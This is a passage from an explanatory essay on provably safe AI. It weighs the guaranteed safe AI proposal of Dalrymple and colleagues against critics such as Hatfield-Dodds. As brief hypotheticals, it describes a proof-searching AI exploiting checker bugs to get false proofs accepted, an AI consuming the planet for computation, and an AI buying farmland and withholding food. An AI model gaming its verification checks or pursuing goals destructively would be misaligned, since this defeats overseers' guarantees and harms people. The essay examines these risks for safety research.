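Some proofs need no model of the world. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, who worked with Dalrymple on the guaranteed safe AI proposal, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. This is a strong result, but correct addition has an exact definition and does not depend on anything outside the computer.

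A proof of safety guarantees that an AI is friendly provided that the specification is adequate, the world model is right, the hardware works and the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The chance of an unfriendly run is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails. If those chances are 5 per cent for the specification, 1 per cent for the world model, 0.1 per cent for the hardware and 0.01 per cent for the checker, the chance of an unfriendly run is at most 6.11 per cent. A perfect checker would lower that limit only to 6.1 per cent.

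The checker is probably the easiest part to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof, however long it is or hard it was to find. But an AI that searches for proofs may also find any bug that makes the checker accept a false proof. Ammann accepts that theorems are true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and expects people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

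Hardware can undermine a correct proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can change bits in neighbouring rows, and a proof about the software may assume this can't happen. They propose building systems from simple components with their own proofs, including a mechanism that reveals tampering.

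On one view, a proof checker would be enough if we knew physics perfectly. The first AI would prove the second safe, the second would prove the third safe, and the mathematics would still be true after a trillion steps. The main danger, on this view, is unknown physics, which could always turn out to behave in exactly the way that ruins the plan. A possible reply is that every decision involves uncertainty, and an AI can take precautions against what it does not know.

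Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough to prove an AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which those laws alone do not determine. The specification could also be wrong. For example, an AI that was proved to stay committed to making the right decision might kill everyone before it decides, by turning the whole planet into computers to work out what the right decision is.

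Specifying friendliness correctly may be the hardest part. A simple measure of harm can work well until a powerful AI looks for actions that satisfy it. Carlson suggests that voluntary, honest transactions would in principle solve the problem of aligning values. But an AI could buy all the farmland in a country at prices the owners gladly accept, and then refuse to grow food.

### Critics of guaranteed safety

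In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposed specifications are far beyond current science. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that screens DNA orders and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that researchers do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

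Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more modest design, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can check it without predicting what each sequence does in the body. But the machine might still make a dangerous pathogen that nobody had thought to list.

They have three replies to the more general objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, as in the formula for q. This is right, but a very uncertain model may give a guarantee too weak to be useful.

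Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. However, causing harm can require less knowledge than preventing it. An AI might know enough to make one harmful plan work even if no one knows enough to rule out every such plan.

Finally, they argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful because other people can then challenge them, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

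Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but he does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that developers who built only such tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to become cheaper, because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity brings its programme closer to the kind of work Hatfield-Dodds supports.

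### What a successful design would refute

The pump with the 10 mg cap shows that some self-improving systems can keep a formal property through any number of modifications. None of the three proposals yet achieves this for a powerful AI with open-ended tasks in the real world. If a design did, anyone who still believed the universal claim would have to argue that the property was the wrong one, or that the proof's assumptions must fail with some minimum probability in every design.

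Proving that an AI has a certain property would not prove that the property is the right one. For example, an AI that provably waits for human approval before every action may do so forever, but whether it is friendly also depends on what people approve.
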